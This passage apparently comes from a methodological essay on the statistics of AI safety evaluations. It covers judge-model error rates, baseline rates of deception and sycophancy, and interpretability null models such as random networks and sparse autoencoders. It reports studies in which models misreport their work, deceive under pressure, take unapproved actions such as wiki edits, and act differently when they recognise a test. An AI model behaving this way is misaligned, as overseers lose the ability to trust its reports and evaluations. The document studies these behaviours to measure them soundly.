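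LHCb then repeated the full analysis with two stricter sets of requirements, one that halved the expected contamination and one that removed more than three quarters of it. The results showed no trend as the requirements tightened, so the estimate of the remaining background was probably about right. That background is still the largest source of systematic uncertainty in R_K, at 2.2%, and the new total systematic uncertainty is larger than the one quoted in 2021.

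None of this required new collisions. According to *Test of lepton universality in b → sℓ+ℓ− decays*, LHCb adopted the strict requirements to improve its statistical precision, so the correction may have begun partly as a by-product of measuring the same ratio more precisely.

The safety team could try something similar with transcripts it already has, provided it also has a batch without the remark. The judge would score both batches again under increasingly strict definitions of misreporting. If the flagged rate with the remark stays at about twice the rate without it, false flags are unlikely to explain the excess. If the two rates converge as the definition tightens, the judge's mistakes probably produced part of the excess. The team would need enough flags left under the strictest definition to tell a trend from noise.

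## Baseline rates in tests of AI behaviour

Honest runs that the judge flags by mistake correspond to LHCb's misidentified hadrons. LHCb could simulate many of its backgrounds, although the simulation missed part of them. No theory predicts how often a language model misreports its work, or how often a judge mistakes honest work for misreporting. A safety team therefore has to measure its background, and each measurement applies to one model, one set of tasks and one judge.

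### What makes up the baseline

In a batch without the remark, the judge may flag a run by mistake, because the model made an honest error that looks like misreporting, or because the model actually misreported and would have done so regardless of the prompt. The baseline rate includes all of these cases.

Models differ widely in how often they deceive without special prompting. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,532 tasks in two versions, a neutral one and one that adds a reason to deceive, such as a warning that missing a deadline could mean replacement. A judge model scored nine models on both. In the neutral version, the rate of deception ranged from 1.5% to 58.3%. Claude Opus 5's rate was 9% in tasks that involved reporting the results of tools, 20% in programming and 58% in long tasks with several steps. GPT 5.6-Sol's was about 2% in all three. A team that takes a 2% baseline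 from another model or kind of task could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

The added reasons to deceive raised the rates by 8 to 97 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of task. A baseline error of a few points hardly matters for effects of that size, but it could explain all of a rise from 2% to 4%.

Tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them, need a control for a similar reason. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine. The models reversed between 15.5% and 34% of their answers (25% on average) when the user contradicted them, and between 4% and 11% (8% on average) when the user only asked whether they were sure. So about three in ten of the reversals after a contradiction probably had nothing to do with the user's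 opinion.

Honest errors are harder to separate from deception, because the same false statement can be either. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) checks what the model answers when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood. If these neutral answers mostly contain the same false claim, the paper counts the claim as an honest error. The paper included only questions that the model had mostly answered correctly in a neutral context. On three fresh attempts, the majority answer was correct again for 70.3% of the questions with the model QwQ and only 46.7% with R1. This is the winner's curse again, since the questions qualified partly because the model had been lucky.

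A judge model can sometimes distinguish honest mistakes from deception using the transcript. In *LH-Deception* (2025), a judge model correctly classified a small arithmetic slip as honest and a tenfold exaggeration supported by a false formula as deception. A human expert disagreed with only 1 of its 16 judgments, which is encouraging, but the sample is small and the 95% interval for the disagreement rate is 1% to 28%.

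In the invented example, the remark that nobody will check the work might make the model careless. It would then make more honest mistakes, some of which would look like misreporting. The remark would have caused the increase in apparent misreporting, but not in the way the team suspects.

### From the flag rate to the true rate

A judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of misreporting runs that it flags. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of honest runs that it leaves unflagged, so its false-positive rate is 1 − q₀. If the model misreports its work in a fraction θ of runs, the expected flag rate is

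p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

When misreporting is rare, nearly all runs are honest, so even a small false-positive rate produces many of the flags. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90%, a flag rate of 2% could mean either that the model never misreports and the judge flags 2% of honest runs, or that the model misreports in 2.2% of runs and the judge never flags an honest one.

Now suppose that the model never misreports, with or without the remark that nobody will check, but that the judge's false-positive rate rises from 2% to 4% when it reads the remark. The team should then expect 16 false flags in 400 runs instead of 8, which is exactly the excess it found. With 1,600 runs the false excess would reach about 5 sigma, because the significance of a fixed bias grows with more data, as it did at LHCb. A control batch without the remark would not reveal the error, because it would correctly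 show a baseline of 2%, and the team would become more confident in a false result.

### How often judges err

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied AI office assistants that remember earlier conversations. They gave an assistant the same messages with and without its memory, and a judge model decided whether each reply was unsafe, for example because it revealed private information. A person then checked 855 pairs of replies.

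| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the judge | 114 (13.3%) | 287 (33.6%) |
| Unsafe according to the person | 83 (9.7%) | 177 (20.7%) |
| Safe replies that the judge flagged | 35 of 772 (4.5%) | 112 of 678 (16.5%) |

Memory did make the assistant less safe, by 11 percentage points according to the person's labels. But the drop was 20 points according to the judge's labels, so almost half of the apparent effect came from the judge's mistakes. In one case the judge marked a reply as revealing information about a patient whom the reply never mentioned. That patient's records were in the memory, which the judge could also read.

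The errors also depended on the kind of office. The judge's false positives rose from 3 without memory to 58 with it in 252 pairs from a simulated university registrar, but only from 0 to 2 in 186 pairs of real Enron emails.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also found that violations became more common as memory accumulated. They argue that judge errors can't explain this trend because none of the error types they identified depends on how much memory there is. That may be right, but the false-positive rate nearly quadrupled when the assistant had any memory. Measuring that rate at each amount of memory would be more convincing.

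Other studies report judge error rates that would be a serious problem when measuring a rare behaviour. The judge in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) agreed with people on 88.9% of the responses they considered deceptive and 88.6% of those they considered honest, which implies a false-positive rate of 11.4%. A judge like this would flag about 46 of 400 honest runs. That count would vary by about 7 by chance, which is nearly as large as the excess of 8 in the example.

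The way papers summarise judge errors can also mislead. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a "false-positive rate" of 9.3% for its judge, based on 60 items labelled by people. This figure is the share of the judge's "lie" labels that people rejected, so it depends on how common lies are in the sample. For example, if a judge flags 90% of runs that contain lies and 9% of honest runs, then 9% of its flags are wrong when half of the runs contain lies, but 83% are wrong when only 2% do.

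Overall agreement has the same weakness. The *DecepEval* judge agreed with people on 97 of 100 sampled cases. If a model misreports its work in 2% of runs, a judge that never flags anything is right 98% of the time.

Human labels aren't perfect either. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) had two people label 100 replies to check a judge that looked for several forms of sycophancy. The two agreed on only 74% to 83% of replies, depending on the form. One form was accepting a user's one-sided account of a situation. Among the replies where the two agreed about this form, they found it in 30% and the judge found it in 52%.

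### Correcting the rate with human labels

If a team knows its judge's error rates, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

θ̂ = (p̂ + q̂₀ − 1) / (q̂₀ + q̂₁ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges and add confidence intervals. The team estimates the two error rates from a calibration set of transcripts that both people and the judge have labelled.

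With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, the example's flag rate of 4% becomes a true rate of (0.04 − 0.02)/0.88, or 2.3%. The uncertainty comes from the runs and from the calibration set:

variance = [p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − θ̂)² q̂₀(1 − q̂₀)/m₀ + θ̂² q̂₁(1 − q̂₁)/m₁] / (q̂₀ + q̂₁ − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of runs, m₀ the number of honest transcripts in the calibration set and m₁ the number of dishonest ones. With 400 independent runs, 200 honest transcripts and 50 dishonest ones, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. With unlimited runs it would still be 1.1 points, so more runs alone could never put the estimate of 2.3% much more than two standard errors above zero. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the honest transcripts. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labelling effort gives about 11 honest transcripts for each dishonest one in this case.

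They also calculate when this procedure is more precise than having people label the same number of randomly chosen runs without using the judge. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both would have to exceed about 98.2% for a true rate of 2%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, and none was accurate enough to make the procedure more precise at any true rate.

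Prediction-powered inference takes a different approach. People label a random subset of the runs under test, and the team adds the average difference between their labels and the judge's to the judge's overall flag rate. A refinement called PPI++ also decides how much to rely on the judge:

θ̂ = (human rate in the subset) + λ × (judge's rate in all runs − judge's rate in the subset)

The weight λ is near 1 for a good judge and near 0 for a useless one, so with a useless judge the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), PPI++ is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labels are yes or no. But the human-labelled calibration set has to resemble the runs under test. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the behaviour is more common in the calibration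 set than in those runs, while the Rogan–Gladen correction does not.

In the example, prediction-powered inference would reveal the suspicious judge's errors, because people would read transcripts that contain the remark. But the estimate would not be very precise. If people read 100 of the 400 transcripts and the judge's flags are all wrong, the estimated rate is close to zero with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is as large as the effect in question.

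For rare behaviours, checking every flag is more efficient. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* does this wherever flags are few, and multiplies the flag rate by the share that turn out to be correct. It also hides which version of the model produced each answer when the format allows. One weakness is that another AI model did the checking, with no human comparison. But a safety team could easily have people read the 16 flagged transcripts and about 8 more from a control batch of equal size, mixed together and with the remark removed. This would eliminate the false positives that people can recognise, but it wouldn't find misreporting that the judge missed.

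### When the judge's errors depend on the condition

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates in the calibration set and in the test. If the team in the example calibrates its judge on transcripts without the remark, it will use a false-positive rate of 2% instead of the correct 4%. The corrected misreporting rate will then be 2.3%, although the model never misreports.

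This error can be large, as the data on assistants with memory show. Correcting the judge's 33.6% with its error rates on replies without memory gives 32.0%, but the person found 20.7%. The correction leaves 11.3 of the 12.9 percentage points of bias, and a reader might trust the figure more because it is "corrected".

Correcting for a judge's errors can make a comparison between models less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. One judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind, and a Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. With separate error rates for each model, the estimated difference was close to zero, but the 95% interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly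 put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true value.

Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, separately for each model under comparison. A large difference in J is a warning not to use the same correction for both. Comparing J helps with the biology questions, where it was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other, but would probably not help with a rare behaviour. In the example, the remark makes the judge more suspicious, which lowers J only from 0.88 to 0.86 but produces the entire excess.

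A small calibration set is not enough to detect the change either. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the Rogan–Gladen correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar comments. Its judge was right about 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the 95% interval for its false-positive rate is about 1% to 9%. The paper also assumes that error rates measured on pairs involving AI reviews hold for pairs of human reviews, and calls this "plausible but untested". An 80% chance of distinguishing a false-positive rate of 2% from one of 4% would require labelling about 1,140 honest transcripts of each kind.

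The team can test the judge without running the model again by inserting the remark into each prompt in a control batch's transcripts and giving them to the judge a second time. This is perhaps the closest thing the team has to a simulated background. The model's behaviour is identical in both versions, so a consistent increase in flags must come from the judge. If the remark adds 2 percentage points to the false-positive rate, about 8 new flags should appear in 400 transcripts. The team could also delete the remark from every transcript before the judge reads it, although the model's replies may still refer to the remark.

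### What more control runs can and cannot fix

Control runs account for false positives and honest mistakes that are equally common with and without the remark. They don't account for errors that the remark causes or for other differences between the two batches.

| Source of uncertainty | Do more control runs reduce it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation in the number of control flags | Yes | Using the same tasks in both batches |
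| False positives that the remark causes | No | Hiding the remark from the judge, or checking every flag |
| Honest mistakes that the remark causes | No | Instructions that separate mistakes from false claims |
| Prompts that differ in more than the remark | No | Changing only the remark |
| A model that changes between batches | No | Running both batches at the same time |

Some uncertainties don't shrink with more control runs, and they limit how high the expected significance can go. If the remark could plausibly change the judge's false-positive rate by about 1 percentage point, the expected significance of a 2-point excess can't exceed about 2 sigma.

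### An upper limit from zero events

Sometimes the control runs contain no events at all. This doesn't prove that the baseline is zero, but it does limit how high it can be. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of no events in *n* independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

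In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) present ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds reported incidents in which AI agents caused harm, such as deleting a company's database, and pairs each one with a control that lacks only the suspected cause. They repeated 15 of these tests with one model, GPT-5.6-luna. In one test, the agent edited a wiki without approval in 12 of 30 sessions when the suspected cause was present and in none of 60 when it was absent. Across the 12 tests whose repeats included controls, none of the 600 control sessions ended in harm, so the upper limit on the average rate of harm in the controls is 3/600, or 0.5%.

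This limit applies to one model in those 12 controls, and the sessions are clustered by test. In the most extreme case, where every session of a test would end the same way, the 600 sessions would give only as much information as 12 independent ones, and the upper limit for similar tests in general would be 22%.

The controls may be so clean partly because a program checked for harm, for example by looking for missing files, so a suspicious judge could not add false positives. A low baseline makes a small number of events much more convincing. If the example's baseline were 0.5%, the team would expect 2 flags in 400 runs, and 16 flags would be more than 6 sigma. Where possible, the team should therefore choose tasks in which a program can detect misreporting, for example by comparing the model's claim that it ran tests with a log of its commands.

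By the same formula, if people read 30 unflagged transcripts and find no misreporting, up to about 10% of unflagged runs could still contain misreporting that the judge missed.

### When the second sample comes from a different system

A company can change its AI model between a team's first batch and its replication, whereas protons behave the same way from year to year. In April 2025, as Jittham recounts, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it agreed with users too readily. A team that tested sycophancy before and after the withdrawal could have got different results even if both were correct.

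Klem and Peters nearly had this problem. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May 2026, the day after they finished collecting one set of replies and two days before they began another. They noticed and set their software to select the older model. They didn't measure how much the change would have mattered, but the *DecepEval* results suggest that even closely related models can differ a lot. In the neutral programming tasks, the rate of deception was 11.1% for GPT 5.6-Terra and 1.6% for GPT 5.6-Sol.

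The way a team reaches the model can matter just as much. Researchers usually send prompts through an application programming interface (API), while most people use a chat website, where the company may add its own instructions. Klem and Peters gave the same prompts to four models by both routes. In one test, each model assessed 1,000 personal conflicts twice, once as told by each side. It counted as sycophantic if it told both sides they were not at fault. The model can give only one of two answers, so the test needs no judge to score them.

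| Model | Sycophantic through the API | Sycophantic on the chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance, and they appeared in all three repetitions on the websites. A team that found an effect through the API and tried to replicate it on a website might therefore fail, or succeed too easily, for reasons unrelated to whether the original effect was real. The team couldn't apply the same correction to every model, because the direction of the difference varies by model.

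The team can avoid much of this by recording the exact model version and access route, keeping both fixed, and alternating runs with and without the remark. If it has to change something, it should repeat the control runs as well. If the baseline has changed, the two samples are not directly comparable, though the effect of the remark may have changed even if the baseline hasn't.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is in a test. Suppose it misreports its work in 6% of runs when it takes the task to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a third of the runs in the first batch as tests, the overall rate is 4%. If the new scenarios are less realistic and it recognises two thirds of them, the rate falls to 2%, and the remark that nobody will check the work appears to have no effect. Control runs may not reveal the problem, because the remark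 itself could make a prompt look like a test.

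## Chance findings in interpretability research

If a model can recognise tests, a safety team may want to examine its internals as well as its answers. Interpretability researchers try to work out which parts of a network produce a given behaviour. A typical finding assigns a role to one part, such as a feature or a circuit. A network turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, and a feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for some concept. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together perform a task.

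In the invented example, the team might look for a feature that is more active when the model misreports its work. The background for such a finding is how good an explanation the same method would produce if the network contained no such mechanism. To measure this background, the team first has to choose a null model, which describes a network without the mechanism, and this choice can determine the result.

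| Null model | What the researcher changes | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Assigns labels such as "misreported" to runs at random | The activations are related to the label |
| Random network | Replaces all the learned weights with random numbers | Training created the relationship |
| Random layers | Randomises the layers but keeps the embeddings, the learned numbers that represent each word at the input | The layers compute something that the input didn't already contain |
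| Random part of the same size | Swaps the feature or circuit for a random one | This particular part matters |

Suppose a model misreports its work mostly in programming tasks. A feature that responds to programming words will then predict the real misreporting labels much better than shuffled ones. An untrained network probably has such features too, since it receives the same words, so the trained model's feature may not predict misreporting any better than an untrained network's.

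### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI research has a similar problem, citing cases in which popular methods gave plausible explanations of random networks. These methods include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced the output, and probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. They also include sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction, which matches a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm.

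The paper also includes a small demonstration using BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Some of its activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, at p < 0.05. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these correlations. Findings are harder to screen out when they are far better than guessing but no better than what a random network gives.

To detect those, the paper applies the same method to *B* random networks and counts how many score at least as well as the real one:

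p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 2.3 sigma. A claim of 3 sigma would need at least 740.

The paper used this test on three kinds of probe, each time with 100 randomised networks.

| What the probe predicts | Compared with simple guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
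| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer is much better | No layer is distinguishably better |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Large effects | Only the middle layers are better, and by much less |
| Latitude and longitude of named places (Pythia-160m) | Even the embeddings are much better | The last layers are better |

The place-name results show why the choice of null matters. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The model adds some geographical structure, but comparing it with guessing would also have counted the structure already in its input as the model's contribution.

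Comparing a trained network with a random one measures only what the trained network adds. A trained network can contain information about parts of speech without beating the random one, since much of that information is already in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which forms of explanation they allow, and how they score errors. They would then report the uncertainty, test against an explicit null model, and check whether the evidence supports only one explanation. Most of this is ordinary practice in other sciences, and the paper notes that it need not take much computation, because some null models require only one extra pass through the network.

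### Readable features in random networks

Many of the features researchers study come from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. There are too many features for people to describe by hand, so a language model reads texts that activate each one and writes a description, such as "terms related to measurements". A model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's automated interpretability score.

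In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia family of open research models and on copies with random weights. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, and were further apart for small models. A control that replaced every word with random noise scored near chance.

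Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to more varied tokens, as expected of abstract concepts. In the random models, most features kept responding to one or a few tokens. A description such as "responds to this word" can be accurate for a random network, because the network still passes on the words it receives. The score therefore measures whether a description is correct, and a correct description need not concern anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

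In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network but randomised part of the autoencoder. One version fixed the feature directions at random values, and another let them move only within about 37 degrees of their random starting directions. The second version had an interpretability score of 0.87, nearly matching the 0.90 of ordinary autoencoders.

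It also matched them in a test of causal editing, scoring 0.73 to their 0.72. In this test, researchers alter the features for "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan but still says that its people speak French. Success at this kind of edit is often the strongest argument that a feature is real.

Trained autoencoders do better against the stricter null, in which the directions are completely fixed. Its editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary autoencoder at similar settings. In another type of autoencoder, the features reproduced 85% of the variance when fully trained and 58% when their directions were fixed. So trained features beat random directions but not directions that stay fairly near a random start. In a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, staying within 37 degrees of the start still leaves a lot of room to learn, so one could reasonably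 object that the looser null isn't very random. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of autoencoders.

They also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three types recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common, although they reproduced 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. This is a particular concern for safety teams because a feature for deception may well be rare.

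### Screening 16,000 features

Suppose the safety team tests 16,000 features for a link with misreporting and keeps every feature that reaches 2.49 sigma, the expected significance in the invented example. The chance of a fluctuation that large is 0.0064 for each feature, so even if none of them has anything to do with misreporting, the team should expect

16,000 × 0.0064 ≈ 102 hits.

Correlation between the features doesn't change this average, but it makes the number of hits vary more from one screening to the next. One of the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained has 73,728 features, which would give an average of about 470 hits. The team could read its 102 features, find a few with suggestive descriptions, and build a convincing story around them.

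Suppose that 20 of the features really are linked to misreporting, each with an expected significance of 2.49 sigma. About half of them will pass, so the team gets 10 real hits among roughly 112. If it tests all 112 again on fresh runs with the same threshold, about 5 real features and 0.7 chance ones should remain. The team could instead use a stricter threshold in the first screening. To keep the chance of any false hit below 5%, the standard for global significance, it would need a threshold of about 4.5 sigma. Each real feature would then have only a 2% chance of passing, so the team would probably find none. Retesting is better here, though it still loses three quarters of the real features.

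A retest filters out features that were linked to misreporting by chance, but not features that are linked to it only through the wording of the prompts. Features of the second kind will pass every retest, just as an error caused by a wrong baseline will recur in new runs. The team can look for them by repeating the screening on a network with random weights, or by testing only on prompts with similar wording.

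Picking the best of many features also inflates benchmark scores. In one test, Korznikov and colleagues measured how accurately the single best feature for a concept, such as the topic of a news story, predicted that concept. Autoencoders with fixed random directions reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as trained ones, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

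### How much circuits change

To find a circuit, researchers usually replace one connection's activation with its value from an altered prompt and measure how much the output changes. They average this change over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest average effects. Measuring every connection exactly is slow, so most researchers approximate the effects using gradients.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the stability of interpretability results using three models and three simple language tasks. For a typical connection in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact score from prompt to prompt was about half the average score. With approximate scores, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

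They then drew 100 new samples of prompts from the original set and searched for the circuit with each one. On average, 56% of the connections in either of two such circuits were in both. Oddly, this overlap was higher with newly generated data sets (79%) and paraphrased prompts (80%).

The choice of method could matter far more. In one model and task, two reasonable combinations of settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections with only 3 in common. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so neither was clearly better by the usual measure of quality.

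Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the circuits found under resampling overlap by more than 80% on average. Using more prompts should help a team reach that level, because each connection's score is an average over prompts, but it won't show which circuit is right when different methods produce different ones.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about the same model, GPT-2 small. The model's task was to identify who receives something. For example, if Mary and John visit a shop and John hands someone a drink, the model should name Mary. Mahale varied seven choices, including the discovery method, how connections were disabled, the evaluation metric and the sample of prompts, and took every option from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced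 a circuit. He then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour arises and how many components it involves.

The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. The two most common explanations were that the behaviour came from many components, mainly in the early layers (41% of the analyses), and that it came from a few components, mainly in the late layers (28%).

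| Pairs of analyses compared | Share that give different statements |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73% |
| Same sample of prompts | 73% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59% |
| Same circuit size | 27% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42% |

Much of the disagreement therefore came from circuit size, which depended on the other choices. The remaining finding is fairly modest. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones agreed with one another more often than random ones did, so they contain some information about the model. But this advantage came from small circuits. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, the random circuits agreed more often. A random circuit is a poor null model at that size because it is spread over the whole network and nearly always leads to the same statement.

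The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale doesn't claim the percentages apply to larger models. More than half of the surviving analyses used the same metric, because the other metrics often produced no circuit. Still, using the same prompts made almost no difference to the disagreement, so the choice of analysis acts here like a systematic uncertainty, and a larger sample of prompts would probably not have helped much.

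### Different circuits with the same function

Some researchers reply that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Testing this requires intervening on the model, either by running it with only one circuit intact or by moving activations from one condition to another.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models for circuits that perform a copying task. The model is given a sequence of words, some unrelated words, and the start of the first sequence again, and has to supply the next word. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixture, and ran the search three times per condition in each model. This gave 75 circuits, which differed in structure from band to band. A researcher who compared only their structure might have concluded that the models copy rare and common words by different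 mechanisms.

The interventions instead suggested that the bands shared a common mechanism. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one band also improved performance on the others. A core that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Swapping internal activations between bands also supported this conclusion.

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed that the rules used different components, and found that their tests distinguished the two. They also calculated their statistical power, which few interpretability papers do. The tests had an 80% chance of detecting a circuit that was better on its own band by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so they could have missed a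 smaller advantage.

Mahale responds that his circuits are not interchangeable. Two of them were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but independent circuits with the same accuracies would agree nearly as often. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.015.

This answer is weaker than it looks. A third of his circuits had only 10 connections, and these were right about 51% of the time. That is probably no better than choosing between the two names at random, so these circuits hardly explain how the model does the task. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, so for them a kappa near zero means only that their few mistakes fell on different prompts.

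The two studies also used different discovery methods. Bayat Makou and colleagues removed connections one at a time and checked the effect. In their larger models, circuits found this way kept 79 to 99% of the model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from a gradient-based method, like those used by Mahale and by Méloux and colleagues, kept 2 to 15%. Some of the instability may come from poor approximations, in which case better methods would reduce it. Méloux and colleagues expect other methods to be unstable too, because any method has to average variable scores and then decide which connections to keep.

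How a researcher intervenes also affects the result. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component in it, including those the discovery method rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A safety team that reads about a highly accurate circuit should check whether the rejected connections were kept in the test.

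### Prompts, training runs and models

As in an evaluation, testing more prompts strengthens only a claim about the network tested. For a claim about a way of training models, the sample size is the number of networks trained separately from different random seeds. Suppose the team trains five such networks and finds that a feature raises misreporting in all of them. If the direction of the effect were random, all five would show an increase one time in 32, which corresponds to 1.9 sigma. If the team counts only directions, adding prompts can't raise that figure. Ten networks that all agree would give 3.1 sigma, and reaching 5 sigma would take 22. The team could use fewer networks if it also used the sizes of the effects and assumed that they follow a bell curve, but few teams can afford to train even five large models.

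A claim about language models in general needs evidence from different model families. The five Pythia models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied differ in size but share a developer and a training dataset, so they are weaker evidence than five unrelated models would be. Stability may also depend on model size. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits varied more in two models with about a billion parameters than in the much smaller GPT-2.

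The word "seed" can be misleading in these papers. Mahale's seeds only select prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends repeating an interpretability method with several seeds and reporting which findings appear every time, but every run analyzes the same trained network. A finding can therefore pass that check and still be absent from a second network trained in the same way.

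### What a power calculation can cover

A power calculation works for a claim about the measured effect of an intervention. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, turns such claims into averages that a researcher can estimate to a chosen precision. One of his examples is the task with Mary and John. He corrupts the prompt so that the model loses its preference for "Mary", then restores a circuit's activations from the original prompt. The score is the share of the preference that returns:

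recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

He limits the score to between 0 and 1. To estimate its average to within ε with a chance of error of at most δ, it is then enough to have

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent prompts. For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, that means 738 prompts, and for 1 point it means about 18,400. These numbers are safe but wasteful if the scores vary little. Asiaee therefore also uses a betting test, like the gambler's test for flagged runs. He tested five circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads, the components that move information between words. All five had a recovery between 0.959 and 0.972, and the betting test needed only 102 to 118 prompts to establish that each was above 0.90.

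The safety team could plan a similar experiment. If it expects switching off a feature to lower misreporting from 4% to 2%, it needs about 1,140 independent runs with the feature on and 1,140 with it off to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at p < 0.05. It should also switch off random directions of the same size, to check whether any disturbance of the model has the same effect.

But the calculation can't show that an explanation is right. All five of Asiaee's circuits passed at 0.90, and more prompts would only make each pass more certain. In another experiment, he simplified a small image classifier by keeping a random half of the neurons in one layer. Under mild interventions, the simplified network still matched the original 95% of the time. Under harsher ones, it matched 52% of the time, and the best method of choosing neurons deliberately matched only 69%. The result depended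 on the choice of intervention, and more data can't settle which intervention to use. Asiaee says that his method estimates an effect and leaves open whether the explanation captures the network's causal structure.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A and a circuit containing only B both reproduce the network's output perfectly, so testing more inputs would not help to choose between them.

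The common test of necessity also misleads when two paths, A and B, can each do the same job. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a part's necessity as the share of performance the network loses when someone replaces that part's activations. Switching off A doesn't reduce performance, because B takes over, and the same holds for B, so both have a necessity of zero. If misreporting worked like this, a safety team could find one of the two paths, switch it off, and see no change.

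The right interventions identify the correct circuit. If the input is 0 and a researcher forces A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving the circuit that contains both. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions would distinguish the candidate circuits.

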